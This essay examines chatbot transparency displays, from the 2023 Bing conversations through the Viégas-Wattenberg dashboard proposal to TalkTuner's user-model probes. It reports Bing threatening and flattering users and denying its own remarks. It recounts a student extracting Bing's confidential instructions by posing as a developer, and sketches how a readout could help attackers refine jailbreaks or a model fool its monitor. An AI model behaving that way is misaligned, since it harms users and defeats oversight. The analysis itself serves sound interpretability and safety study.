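# Transparency displays for chatbots: what text leaves out, and whether showing it reduces harmful dialogue

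## What a chat window shows and what the model computes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. An ordinary chat window shows the user's messages and the model's replies. To produce each reply, the model also computes many things that the window doesn't show, including rough estimates of who the user is and what role the model itself is playing.

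A transparency display is anything an interface shows beside or within a chatbot's replies to tell the user about the system's state, reliability, goals or nature. Since 2023 researchers have proposed and built several, such as a panel showing the system's inferences about its user, a personality chart that updates during the conversation, coloured marks on doubtful sentences, and a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Most are meant to reduce the harm people experience from talking with a chatbot by letting them see more of the system. Judging whether they do requires some terms from interpretability research, which studies the insides of neural networks, and from research on how people use automated advice.

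### From message to reply

Suppose a user writes, "I have been feeling lonely recently." Software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A token may be a whole word or part of one; a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may become several tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands long) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

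Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the work of the layers as additions to a running total. In each layer a component named attention carries information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "lonely" picks up something from "I" and "feeling". A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the total after layer ℓ is

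h_ℓ = h_0 + the attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the vector that the token started with. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

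Researchers can also apply that final multiplication early, at a middle layer, to see which word the model would produce if the computation stopped there. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the twenty most likely continuations at layer 6 and ranks first by the last layer, but a user would see only the final output, C.

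The words the model almost produced are a small part of what a chat window leaves out. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers recovered far more from the residual stream than the next word, including whether a statement is true and, when the model had made up an answer, what the correct answer was. That information would be useful to someone deciding whether to believe a reply.

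### Directions and projection

One number from an activation seldom means much, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list of numbers that correspond to more or less of a concept such as sycophancy. A common method is to take the average activation over replies that show a trait and subtract the average over replies that show its opposite. For personality traits, the result is called a persona vector. Researchers can then project any activation onto the direction to measure how far along it the activation lies.

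Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, compute the score as

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

Here a is the activation and v is the trait vector. The dot product a · v comes from multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, and ‖v‖² is the squared length of v.

In a two-dimensional example with trait vector v = (3, 4) and activation a = (2, 1), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and the squared length of v is 3² + 4² = 25. The score is 10/25 = 0.4, so the part of the activation along the trait direction is 0.4 times the trait vector, or (1.2, 1.6). The rest of the activation, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the trait direction and does not affect the score. An activation of (4, −3) would score zero, and a negative score would suggest the opposite trait.

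Dividing by the squared length of the trait vector puts each score in units of that vector, which helps when the vectors differ in size. A sycophancy score of 0.4 does not mean that a reply is 40 per cent sycophantic. Karny and colleagues also caution that a raw score of 0.5 for empathy and one of 0.5 for toxicity may still represent different levels of expression, so a designer has to rescale the scores before showing both on one chart.

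The idea that concepts correspond to straight directions has decent support. Simple classifiers find such directions across many models and concepts, and adding a direction to a model's activations often changes its behaviour in the expected way. But researchers have also found concepts that do not fit the pattern, so it is unclear how much of a model works this way. Barez and colleagues call the idea a useful approximation "rather than a universal law". Even a direction that works may capture only part of a concept. For example, researchers found one that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may well represent refusal in other places too.

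### Probes, and the gap between reading and use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a model's activations. To build one for a user's age, they would collect conversations with users of known age, record the activations, and fit weights that predict age from them. If the predictions are accurate on new conversations, the activations contain information about age.

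A probe's success at predicting the user's age does not show that the model uses that age to decide what to say. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review, had already found researchers drawing several different conclusions from the same good score. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may be recognising individual words. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. A flexible enough probe can even score well by fitting noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A score of 90 per cent on real labels is weak evidence about the model if the score on random labels is 85 per cent.

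*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a model that counts objects in images, what probes could read from the activations did not reliably indicate what affected the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the objects' activations, but swapping those activations between images did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count.

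Besides swapping activations, researchers can test whether the model uses information by erasing it. In the two-number example, subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the direction, (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, the model probably used the erased information, provided the erasure did not damage something else. If the behaviour does not change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

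How much this matters depends on what a display is for. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a hidden trigger sets off a dangerous behaviour. A simple direction in the activations separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99 per cent on a measure where chance is 50. That is enough for a display that only warns users. But a user who sees "age: over 60" beside a reply may think their age caused the model to answer as it did, and a probe alone cannot establish that. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation or display reflects what actually produced the output.

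### What a display can show

Displays differ in what they put on the screen, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

Some show uncertainty: how likely it is that an answer, or a sentence in it, is wrong. The test is calibration, meaning how closely a level of confidence, or a rating, matches what is being judged. If a system attaches "80 per cent sure" to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. Cautious wording is no guarantee of this. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, treat phrases such as "it may be that" as a way of communicating, separate from calibration. They also found how often replies gesture at support without supplying it. In 368,644 exchanges where a user had responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9 per cent of the chatbot's answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33 per cent contained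 a web address. (These were saved records, which may lack sources that the live page displayed.)

Other displays show goals, such as what a company has instructed its chatbot to achieve. The company can disclose these goals without measuring anything, and users mostly have to trust that the disclosure is accurate.

Probes and projections measure a model's internal state. This state includes the user model, which is the system's internal representation of the person it is talking to, and the system model, which is its representation of itself, including the role it is playing and its attitude to the user. The reasoning that some chatbots write out before an answer is more text from the process that produces the answer, and Biswas and Lin state that it does not reveal internal computation.

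Finally, a display may state that the speaker is a machine. Such a notice is accurate, but its effect on readers is much less clear.

### Harmful dialogue

These displays might reduce several harms, including hostility, sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions, encouragement of self-harm, dependence on the chatbot and false claims stated with confidence. Some of these are much easier than others for a user to notice without a display.

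Readers can see hostility, such as insults and threats, in a single message, but they often can't see sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues point out that a chatbot can flatter users by disagreeing with them. For example, it may tell a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them. For the paper, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026 according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), the researchers gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent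 of cases. A single reply would not have alerted the person who got it, because personal questions rarely have an answer to check against.

Reinforcement of delusions and encouragement of self-harm are the most serious harms and the hardest to study. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) mentions high-profile cases alleging that chatbot conversations contributed to psychotic episodes or suicide. It would be unethical to run the experiment that would settle these allegations. Dependence is easier to measure but forms slowly. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a dependency scale that its developers tested in six studies with 1,333 participants. One of the scale's three components is preoccupation with the tool.

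*Mata v. Avianca* is a well-known court case involving confident falsehoods from an AI system. The system invented judicial decisions, lawyers submitted them, and a federal court sanctioned the lawyers.

### Understanding, trust, reliance and wellbeing

A study of a transparency display can measure four different outcomes: understanding, trust, reliance, and wellbeing or harm. Understanding is whether the user's picture of the system is right. Karny and colleagues had participants rate a chatbot on six traits and compared the ratings with scores from the model's activations, so that a smaller gap meant better calibration. This comparison is only as good as those scores. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether people accept, check or reject the output. Wellbeing or harm is what happens to the person afterwards. A gain in one of these outcomes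 may not bring a gain in the next.

People can come to trust a chatbot more within half an hour without understanding it any better. In the experiment by Karny and colleagues, 81 participants held two ten-minute chats with no display. By the end, they rated their own ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their trust had risen by 0.27 points, but their judgments of the chatbot had not become more accurate.

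Trust is also only loosely related to reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow an AI system's recommendations, which accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation between people. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI answers, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, yet they relied heavily on those answers.

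Neither more nor less reliance is good in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results without making that distinction, but will also accept the system's errors. These definitions require a known right answer, so they suit quiz questions and diagnoses better than personal decisions such as whether to leave one's husband.

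On personal questions, studies that follow people up provide better evidence. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or, as a control, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no better than that of the control group. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found a benefit, but it measured how people felt in the moment and compared chatting with writing a journal. The two results are compatible, because a better mood on the day is weak evidence about the following month.

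Trust and harm can even rise together. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one adjusted to be less sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to come back. On seven-point scales, they were also about one point surer that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The sycophantic chatbot would therefore have scored higher in a survey of user satisfaction. The experiment recorded people's intentions straight after the chat, so it is unknown whether any friendships suffered.

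## The Bing conversations of 2023 and the proposal for a chatbot dashboard

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to people on a waiting list. The chatbot ran on technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within days, some of these users posted conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them. That May, Harvard computer scientists Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) quoted one of the conversations in *The System Model and the User Model* and argued that a chatbot, like a car, should have a dashboard.

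### What Bing wrote to its testers

*Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduced much of the quoted conversation, which began when a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet, because the year was 2022. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. The user asked why it sounded aggressive, and it answered that it was only being assertive. It then wrote "You have not been a good user", called itself "a good Bing" and added a smiling emoji. The chat window offered the user a button for apologising.

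The Washington Post article *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* calls this exchange "alleged", and the newspaper could not verify similar screenshots. Willison thought they were probably real because they resembled what other testers were seeing.

Journalists soon had conversations with Bing too. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour chat in which Roose asked Bing to imagine its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide. After about an hour, Bing gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, wrote that it was in love with him, and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, followed by more declarations of love.

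Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot towards strange territory. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, had to push less. Bing became defensive after he asked it a handful of questions about its past mistakes. It eventually compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

### Microsoft's response

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two likely causes: a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The first doesn't fit O'Brien's conversation very well. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why Bing had declared its love.

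Microsoft's later *The new Bing & Edge* post announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users had to clear the conversation after each session before starting another. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six turns and then, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), to eight by early March. Bing also began to refuse many questions with a stock apology. In NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi played down the scale of the problem, citing a handful of cases among about a million testers.

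Microsoft introduced a small transparency display along with the six-turn limit. It put a turn counter and "stoplights" under each reply so that users could see when they would have to start again. The lights measured only the length of the conversation, so they would have looked the same after four routine questions as after four that had made Bing hostile.

### The dashboard proposal

Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a display beside the conversation that would show the model's internal state and update as the user and the chatbot talk. Cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers because people use machines more safely when they can see what is going on inside. A chatbot is much more complicated than an oven, but its users see only the conversation.

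Such a display needs something understandable to show. Viégas and Wattenberg rely on what they call the world model hypothesis, which is that important parts of a neural network's behaviour depend on an understandable internal model of some part of its world. One piece of evidence came from an experiment they had both worked on. The researchers trained a language model only on transcripts of the board game Othello and found that it had learned an internal representation of the board. Nobody had designed that representation, whereas Tesla's engineers built the model of the road that a Tesla car shows on its touchscreen.

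Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that the hypothesis is controversial and that language models might be little more than haphazard collections of statistics. But a dashboard does not require the hypothesis to hold everywhere. A network might contain a few understandable models among many memorised patterns, and those few would be worth displaying if they affected what the network did.

They expect the user model and the system model to matter in almost any conversation. They illustrate the user model with Portuguese, in which a speaker usually has to choose masculine or feminine forms to address someone. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping a user pick clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine ones when she mentioned that she might wear a dress. In English, the same assumption could have shaped the advice without showing in the grammar. English speakers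 can sometimes reveal the assumption by giving the chatbot their name and asking it to write about them in the third person.

The switch does not prove that ChatGPT stores a gender for each user. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that a system that only tracked which words tend to occur together might make the same switch after reading "dress". They guess that an internal feature changed from male to female, and in a footnote they leave it to readers at OpenAI to check.

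Gender is only one such assumption. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if a chatbot was giving fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and would care much more if the advice was medical or legal. The user model might also contain a judgment of the user, as Bing's remark about someone not being a good user suggested.

Bing's description of itself as a good chatbot suggested in the same way that it had a system model. A dashboard might usefully draw on the system model to show whether the chatbot is writing fiction or fact, since language models learn from both. It might also show signs of deception or helpfulness. Viégas and Wattenberg do not use the term "self-model" because they want to avoid implying that the system is conscious.

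They drew a mock-up with a panel to the left of a ChatGPT conversation. Users could choose which aspects of the two models to see, and an orange highlight marked any reading that had changed quickly. In the drawing, the highlight marks a switch from factual information to a more fictional response. A student who had asked about a historical event would then know to check the next paragraph, even if it read just like the one before. The dialogue came from ChatGPT, but the panel was speculative and its readings were not real measurements.

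The two researchers called their argument "tentative and untested". They said they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system.

### Four reasons to doubt that text is enough

The case for a dashboard combines four claims about text, and each needs its own evidence.

A chatbot may leave its assumptions unsaid. ChatGPT, for example, can give fashion advice without stating the age and sex it has assumed for the user. Portuguese grammar forces it to reveal the assumed sex, but not the assumed income. A model's activations can also contain a correct answer that its reply leaves out. Users can ask a chatbot what it has assumed, and Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that asking the right questions might work, so unsaid assumptions justify a dashboard only if the chatbot's answers to such questions are unreliable.

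A chatbot may be unable to report its own state. It produces sentences about itself in the same way as all its other sentences, so a plausible self-description need not be accurate. Bing told the *Avatar* user that it was not aggressive in the same message that called the user unreasonable and stubborn. O'Brien reported that when the Associated Press asked for comment, Bing replied that it did not recall comparing anyone to Hitler. That denial is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bing did not remember earlier sessions and may have had nothing to consult. Experiments on how well models explain their own answers provide better evidence, and they belong with the discussion of visible reasoning.

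The tone of a reply may also stay the same while the model's state changes. According to Willison, Bing made up many of the figures when it summarised the finances of the clothing company Gap in Microsoft's launch demonstration. The wording did not distinguish the invented figures from the real ones. The model's activations might not have distinguished them either, because a model may be in much the same state when it invents a figure as when it recalls one.

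Roose's request for help buying a rake is more puzzling. Bing was a helpful search assistant again for one message, then went back to declaring its love. Whatever produced the love messages may have still been active during the shopping advice, and a gauge could then have warned him that changing the subject had not worked. Or the model may have returned to normal and then relapsed. The transcript is consistent with both. To establish that a gauge could give such a warning, researchers would have to find a reading that changes when the text does not and that predicts what comes next.

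Finally, Viégas and Wattenberg claim that a gauge can convey a simple warning faster than a sentence. Drivers, for example, would not want their car to describe its speed in prose. They also point to faces and gestures, which people read while listening to each other. If users only need to know that the system is judging them negatively, a warning light could show this at a glance.

This is plausible, but the claim is about screens, not neural networks, since a turn counter can trigger a warning light, as Bing's did, and so can software that reads the replies. People also have to understand the light. Drivers know what 70 miles an hour is and how to slow down, but someone who sees a "fiction" gauge rise for the first time has to work out what it measures and what to do about it.

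### Whether readers already have the evidence

A serious objection to the proposal, even if all four claims are true, is that the words do the harm. O'Brien did not need a gauge to learn that Bing had become hostile. If a model computes something hostile, the user is no worse off unless it affects the replies, and then the user can see the evidence in the text. A text classifier, a program trained to label passages as threatening, for example, can detect it too. Such a classifier works on any chatbot without access to the model's activations.

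Microsoft seems to have had something like this already. Roose reported that when Bing wrote that its shadow self would want to engineer a deadly virus and steal nuclear codes, a safety filter apparently replaced the message with an error message. O'Brien also saw a toxic answer disappear within seconds. The filter did not remove the messages about Roose's marriage, but possibly only because Microsoft had not set it to detect them.

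Knowing more about the system may not have helped much either. Roose understood in reasonable detail how language models work and still had trouble sleeping after the conversation. O'Brien told NPR that he found the messages deeply unsettling even though he understood the basics. A live reading would have given both men more specific information, but there is no clear reason why seeing "hostile" on a display would have made the insults easier to bear.

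The objection is largely right about open hostility, but it is much weaker when a single conversation does not contain the evidence. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an example that Viégas gave in a talk. A student asked a model about travel from Boston to Hawaii while adjusting the model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status. The model offered both direct and indirect flights when the estimate was set high, but replied that there were no direct flights when it was set low.

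Neither answer would look suspicious by itself. A user or a text classifier would have to see both to notice the difference. A text classifier could classify the user as poor from the user's messages, but the flights depend on how the chatbot's model classified the user, and only a reading from inside that model could show this.

Even so, the user could not have learned from a panel showing "low income" that the answer about flights was false. At best, the panel would have made the user suspicious enough to check elsewhere, and an ordinary flight search would have exposed the error without it. The argument for internal readings is stronger when the user cannot look up the answer, as with sycophantic advice about a quarrel. In those cases too, someone would need to show that the readings detect problems that a good text classifier misses, a comparison Viégas and Wattenberg did not attempt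 in 2023.

Internal readings could also give earlier warning, since the model computes its activations before the words appear. Microsoft's filter acted only after the two journalists had seen the messages. But if a company could tell that its chatbot was about to threaten someone, it would do better to stop the message than to show a warning beside it.

### Choosing what to show, and how

Viégas and Wattenberg expect the choice of which readings to show to be the most important design decision, and they think only extensive experiments can settle it. Accuracy alone does not justify showing a reading. A chatbot that helps programmers may correctly estimate each one's skill, but showing the estimate would reassure some and insult others. The gender a chatbot has assumed is relevant to clothing advice, but automated guesses about gender cause their own problems. As a possible test, they borrow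 the saying that people should ask before speaking whether their words are true, necessary and kind.

A reading that matters for safety might deserve a place on the dashboard even if showing it to the user is unkind. The dashboard proposal suggests highlighting any sign that the system is judging the user negatively, much as a car has a warning light for low fuel. Other readings could stay hidden until they change suddenly. This would keep the panel small, but it would miss a slow change over an hour.

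Viégas and Wattenberg prefer plain dials and lights to cartoon faces for the display. A drawing of a worried face would suggest much more about the system than a measurement could support, and a cartoon of the user would add details the model had never inferred. Old-fashioned gauges would also remind people that they are using a machine. Smiling emojis accompanied some of Bing's most hostile messages, which illustrates the trouble with faces. They leave open whether a chatbot should call itself "I", since avoiding all human language in a conversation would be awkward.

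They also defend showing imperfect readings. On a Tesla's touchscreen, the surrounding cars sometimes flicker or jump between lanes while traffic is stopped at a light. Drivers may find this jarring, but it reminds them that the car's picture of the road can be wrong. Similarly, a reading that wavered between "adult" and "child" could prompt users to state their age.

The dashboard comparison works best when the user can check the reading. A driver can check a speedometer by looking out of the window, and users can check the system's estimate of their age, but they cannot independently check a reading of the system's intentions. If the needle wavered, the model's internal state might be fluctuating or the probe might be poor, and the user could not tell which. If the reading were steady but wrong, the user would have no sign of the error.

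### Dependence on the companies that run the models

Building such a display requires access to the model's activations. Outside designers lack that access when a company runs a model on its own computers and sends out only text, so Viégas and Wattenberg had to leave the question about ChatGPT and gender to OpenAI.

They propose that companies release internal data through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies' software uses to access a model. The data could travel in a separate stream or as markup inside the reply. Plain text has a practical advantage because it passes easily into web pages, messaging services and voice systems, each of which would need its own way to present the data.

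With an API, the provider would still decide which readings to release and how to compute them. A provider might be reluctant to offer a sycophancy gauge if customers liked sycophantic replies, and users could not check whether the gauge was accurate. Outsiders can compute the readings themselves for openly released models, so researchers can test a display on such a model without asking permission.

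### How people or models might exploit a readout

A display that warns ordinary users could also help someone who wants the chatbot to misbehave. Suppose an attacker is trying to get forbidden instructions out of a model. From the text alone, ten failed attempts may all look like the same refusal. With a gauge, the attacker could see which attempt had moved the model furthest towards a bad state, vary that one, and repeat the process until the model produced the instructions.

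Viégas and Wattenberg accept that this might happen but expect the benefits to be greater. They compare the readout to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go but is still worth having. The comparison understates the risk, because the gauge would help an attacker learn how to manipulate the chatbot, whereas a speedometer does not make a car faster. But people were already manipulating Bing without a gauge. Willison recounts that Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained its confidential instructions by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. Researchers could measure how much more effective a readout would make such methods. A simple warning light would presumably give an attacker less useful information than a finely graded scale.

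The model might also exploit the display. If a model were trying to harm people, the display would give users information that the model might not have. Viégas and Wattenberg ask whether the model could learn to fool the display, or trick users into telling it what the display shows. They suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions.

Such a norm would be hard to keep. A user who saw an alarming reading would type a question about it, making the reading part of the conversation. Chatbots that search the web can also find the information online. When von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him, it looked him up and cited his tweets about its confidential instructions.

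### The 2025 version

Viégas and Wattenberg published a revised version of the proposal, *Dashboards for AI* (2025), in *The Bridge*, the journal of the US National Academy of Engineering. They dropped the statement that the idea was untested and added a section on its technical feasibility. In that section, they argue that a few important readings may be enough, and that researchers can often use internal representations to control a model's output in predictable ways. Such control is better evidence than a probe's accuracy. They also mention that Goodfire, a company, and Transluce, a non-profit, were building displays of selected features of a chatbot.

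Some of the wording became more confident and some less. In 2023 they speculated that ChatGPT had a model of the user's gender in every language, and in 2025 they wrote that it appeared to have one. But they changed their description of the user and system models from "universally" important to "generally" important. They still described which readings would help users, and when, as a wide-open question.

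The revision replaces the discussions of imperfect readings, cartoon faces and APIs with an argument that displays should lead to control. Viégas and Wattenberg point to aviation, where the artificial horizon and the altimeter made flying much safer, and suggest that adjustable dashboards could help protect children who use chatbots. They also hope that common measurements would lead to common limits, as speedometers make speed limits practical. Such limits would need readings that mean the same thing on different models.

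The article opens by saying that dashboards can promote user trust. More trust is a doubtful goal for a display meant to show people when a chatbot is going wrong, and the 2023 essay aimed instead to help users judge how much trust was warranted. By 2025 there was at least a working system to test. The revised article cites TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays what a chatbot has inferred about its user and that came from the authors' own laboratory.

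## TalkTuner: a display of what the model infers about the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a working version of the dashboard that Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed a year earlier. TalkTuner shows a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, and lets the user change them. The Harvard group built it on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta. Anyone who downloads the model can inspect its activations. The group wanted a prototype good enough to get reactions from users, and did not expect its readings to be perfect.

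### Training probes on invented users

Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself write both sides of invented ones. In a typical prompt, they requested a conversation between an assistant and a male user that reflected the user's gender. This produced 13,900 conversations averaging 7.5 turns. The labels covered four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three social classes. They also tried a non-binary category, but dropped it because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

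As a check, they asked a stronger model, GPT-4, to guess the invented users' attributes from the conversations. Its guesses matched the labels in 88 per cent of the conversations for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for class. The check failed for education, because GPT-4 usually could not tell a user's education level unless the user had stated it.

The researchers then added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", as if the chatbot had begun to answer a question about the user. They recorded the activation at the last token, a list of 5,120 numbers. From this list x and a list of learned weights θ, a probe computes

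p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · x)).

The probability p is 0.5 when the dot product θ · x is 0, and about 0.88 when it is 2. Each category has its own probe. For example, one separates older adults from everyone else. Chen and colleagues trained these probes, which they call reading probes, on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best layer gave an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status.

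Asking the chatbot worked much worse. When the researchers added a question about the user's gender, LLaMa2Chat declined to guess in 88 per cent of conversations and gave the labelled answer in only 10 per cent. When they forced it to continue from "I think the gender of this user is", it gave the labelled answer in 86 per cent. In one conversation they examined layer by layer, the middle layers favoured the right gender and the last two layers replaced it with something noncommittal. This is fairly direct evidence that a chatbot's answer about its assumptions can differ from what its activations contain.

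### What the accuracy scores establish

Probe accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 might suggest that the model forms a representation of its user. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the wording of the conversation.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested that directly on the conversations the Harvard group had released. He trained a classifier on counts of single words, pairs of words and short runs of letters, without using a language model. The classifier did about as well as the probes.

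| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Reading probe | Word and letter counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

This is because GPT-3.5 was instructed to make the invented man sound like a man, so the label could be inferred from his words. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by LLaMa2Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that some of the clues were patterns specific to the model writing the dialogue. He concludes that the published scores can't establish whether there is a user model.

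The Harvard group ran one test on real writing, giving LLaMa2Chat five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without further training, the gender probe scored 0.85 on a measure where chance is 0.5, so it had learned more than GPT-3.5's writing patterns. But Reddit users also reveal their gender in what they write, so the evidence for a user model has to come from changing the activations and observing the effect.

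### Changing the model's picture of the user

For this, Chen and colleagues trained a second set, the control probes. These read the activation at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to respond to the request. Their accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.91 to 0.96. The researchers then used each probe's weights as a direction, and added a multiple of it to the activations:

x_new = x + N v,

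where v is the direction for, say, "female" and N is the strength. They set N to 8, applied the change in layers 20 to 29, and repeated it for every token of the reply.

To test whether pushing the model's activations along a probe's direction changed its answers, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, pushed once towards one group and once towards a contrasting one, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which group. Guessing would succeed half the time. With the control probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for all 30 questions on age, all 30 on education, 29 on socioeconomic status and 28 on gender, or success rates of 0.93 to 1.00. With the reading probes, the rates were 0.80 to 0.93. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained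 on activations from when the model was preparing to answer many kinds of request, whereas pushing along a reading probe's direction produces activations that seldom occur in the model.

Some of the differences were harmless or even useful. When the researchers pushed the model towards "older adult", it recommended food that helps prevent heart disease and diabetes. As they increased the strength of "upper class", it suggested steadily more expensive cars and New York apartments.

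Others could do harm. The claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, which Viégas later used in her talk, came from these tests. In the paper's version, the user lives in Los Angeles. When pushed towards "some schooling", the model called DNA "a special book" in its explanation of the central dogma of molecular biology, which could pass as good teaching. But it also said the dogma describes how information passes from one generation of cells to the next, which is wrong. The dogma describes how a cell uses DNA to make RNA and RNA to make protein. The explanation it gave for graduates was correct.

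A classifier that counts words could not have altered a flight recommendation. But the test doesn't show how much the model relies on these directions when nobody interferes. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention because it worked on a few trial questions, and it may exceed anything that occurs in an ordinary chat. Many of the questions also invited different answers for different users, such as how to shave facial hair or how to stay independent "as I age".

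### The panel and the people who tried it

TalkTuner shows the conversation on the right and the panel on the left. Every attribute starts as "unknown". As the user writes, the panel shows the leading category for each attribute with a percentage, and the user can click to see the other categories. Chen and colleagues describe the percentage as the chatbot's confidence, but it comes from the probe, so a low figure may only reflect uncertainty in the probe rather than in the chatbot. Arrows beside each bar let the user set a category to 100 or 0 per cent. The software then steers the model with the control probe and regenerates the last answer.

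Nineteen people tried TalkTuner, eleven women and eight men. All had degrees, nine had doctorates, and 16 were students or researchers. Each person used a plain chat window, then one with the panel, and then one with the panel and its controls. Their tasks were to get advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan. Participants thought aloud as they worked and were interviewed afterward.

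After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. (The researchers had not asked participants about their socioeconomic status.) Eight participants were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. The accuracy is less impressive given that at least 17 of the 19 participants were between 18 and 34 and all had been to college. A panel that always showed "adult" and "college and beyond", with a random guess for gender, would have averaged about 80 per cent.

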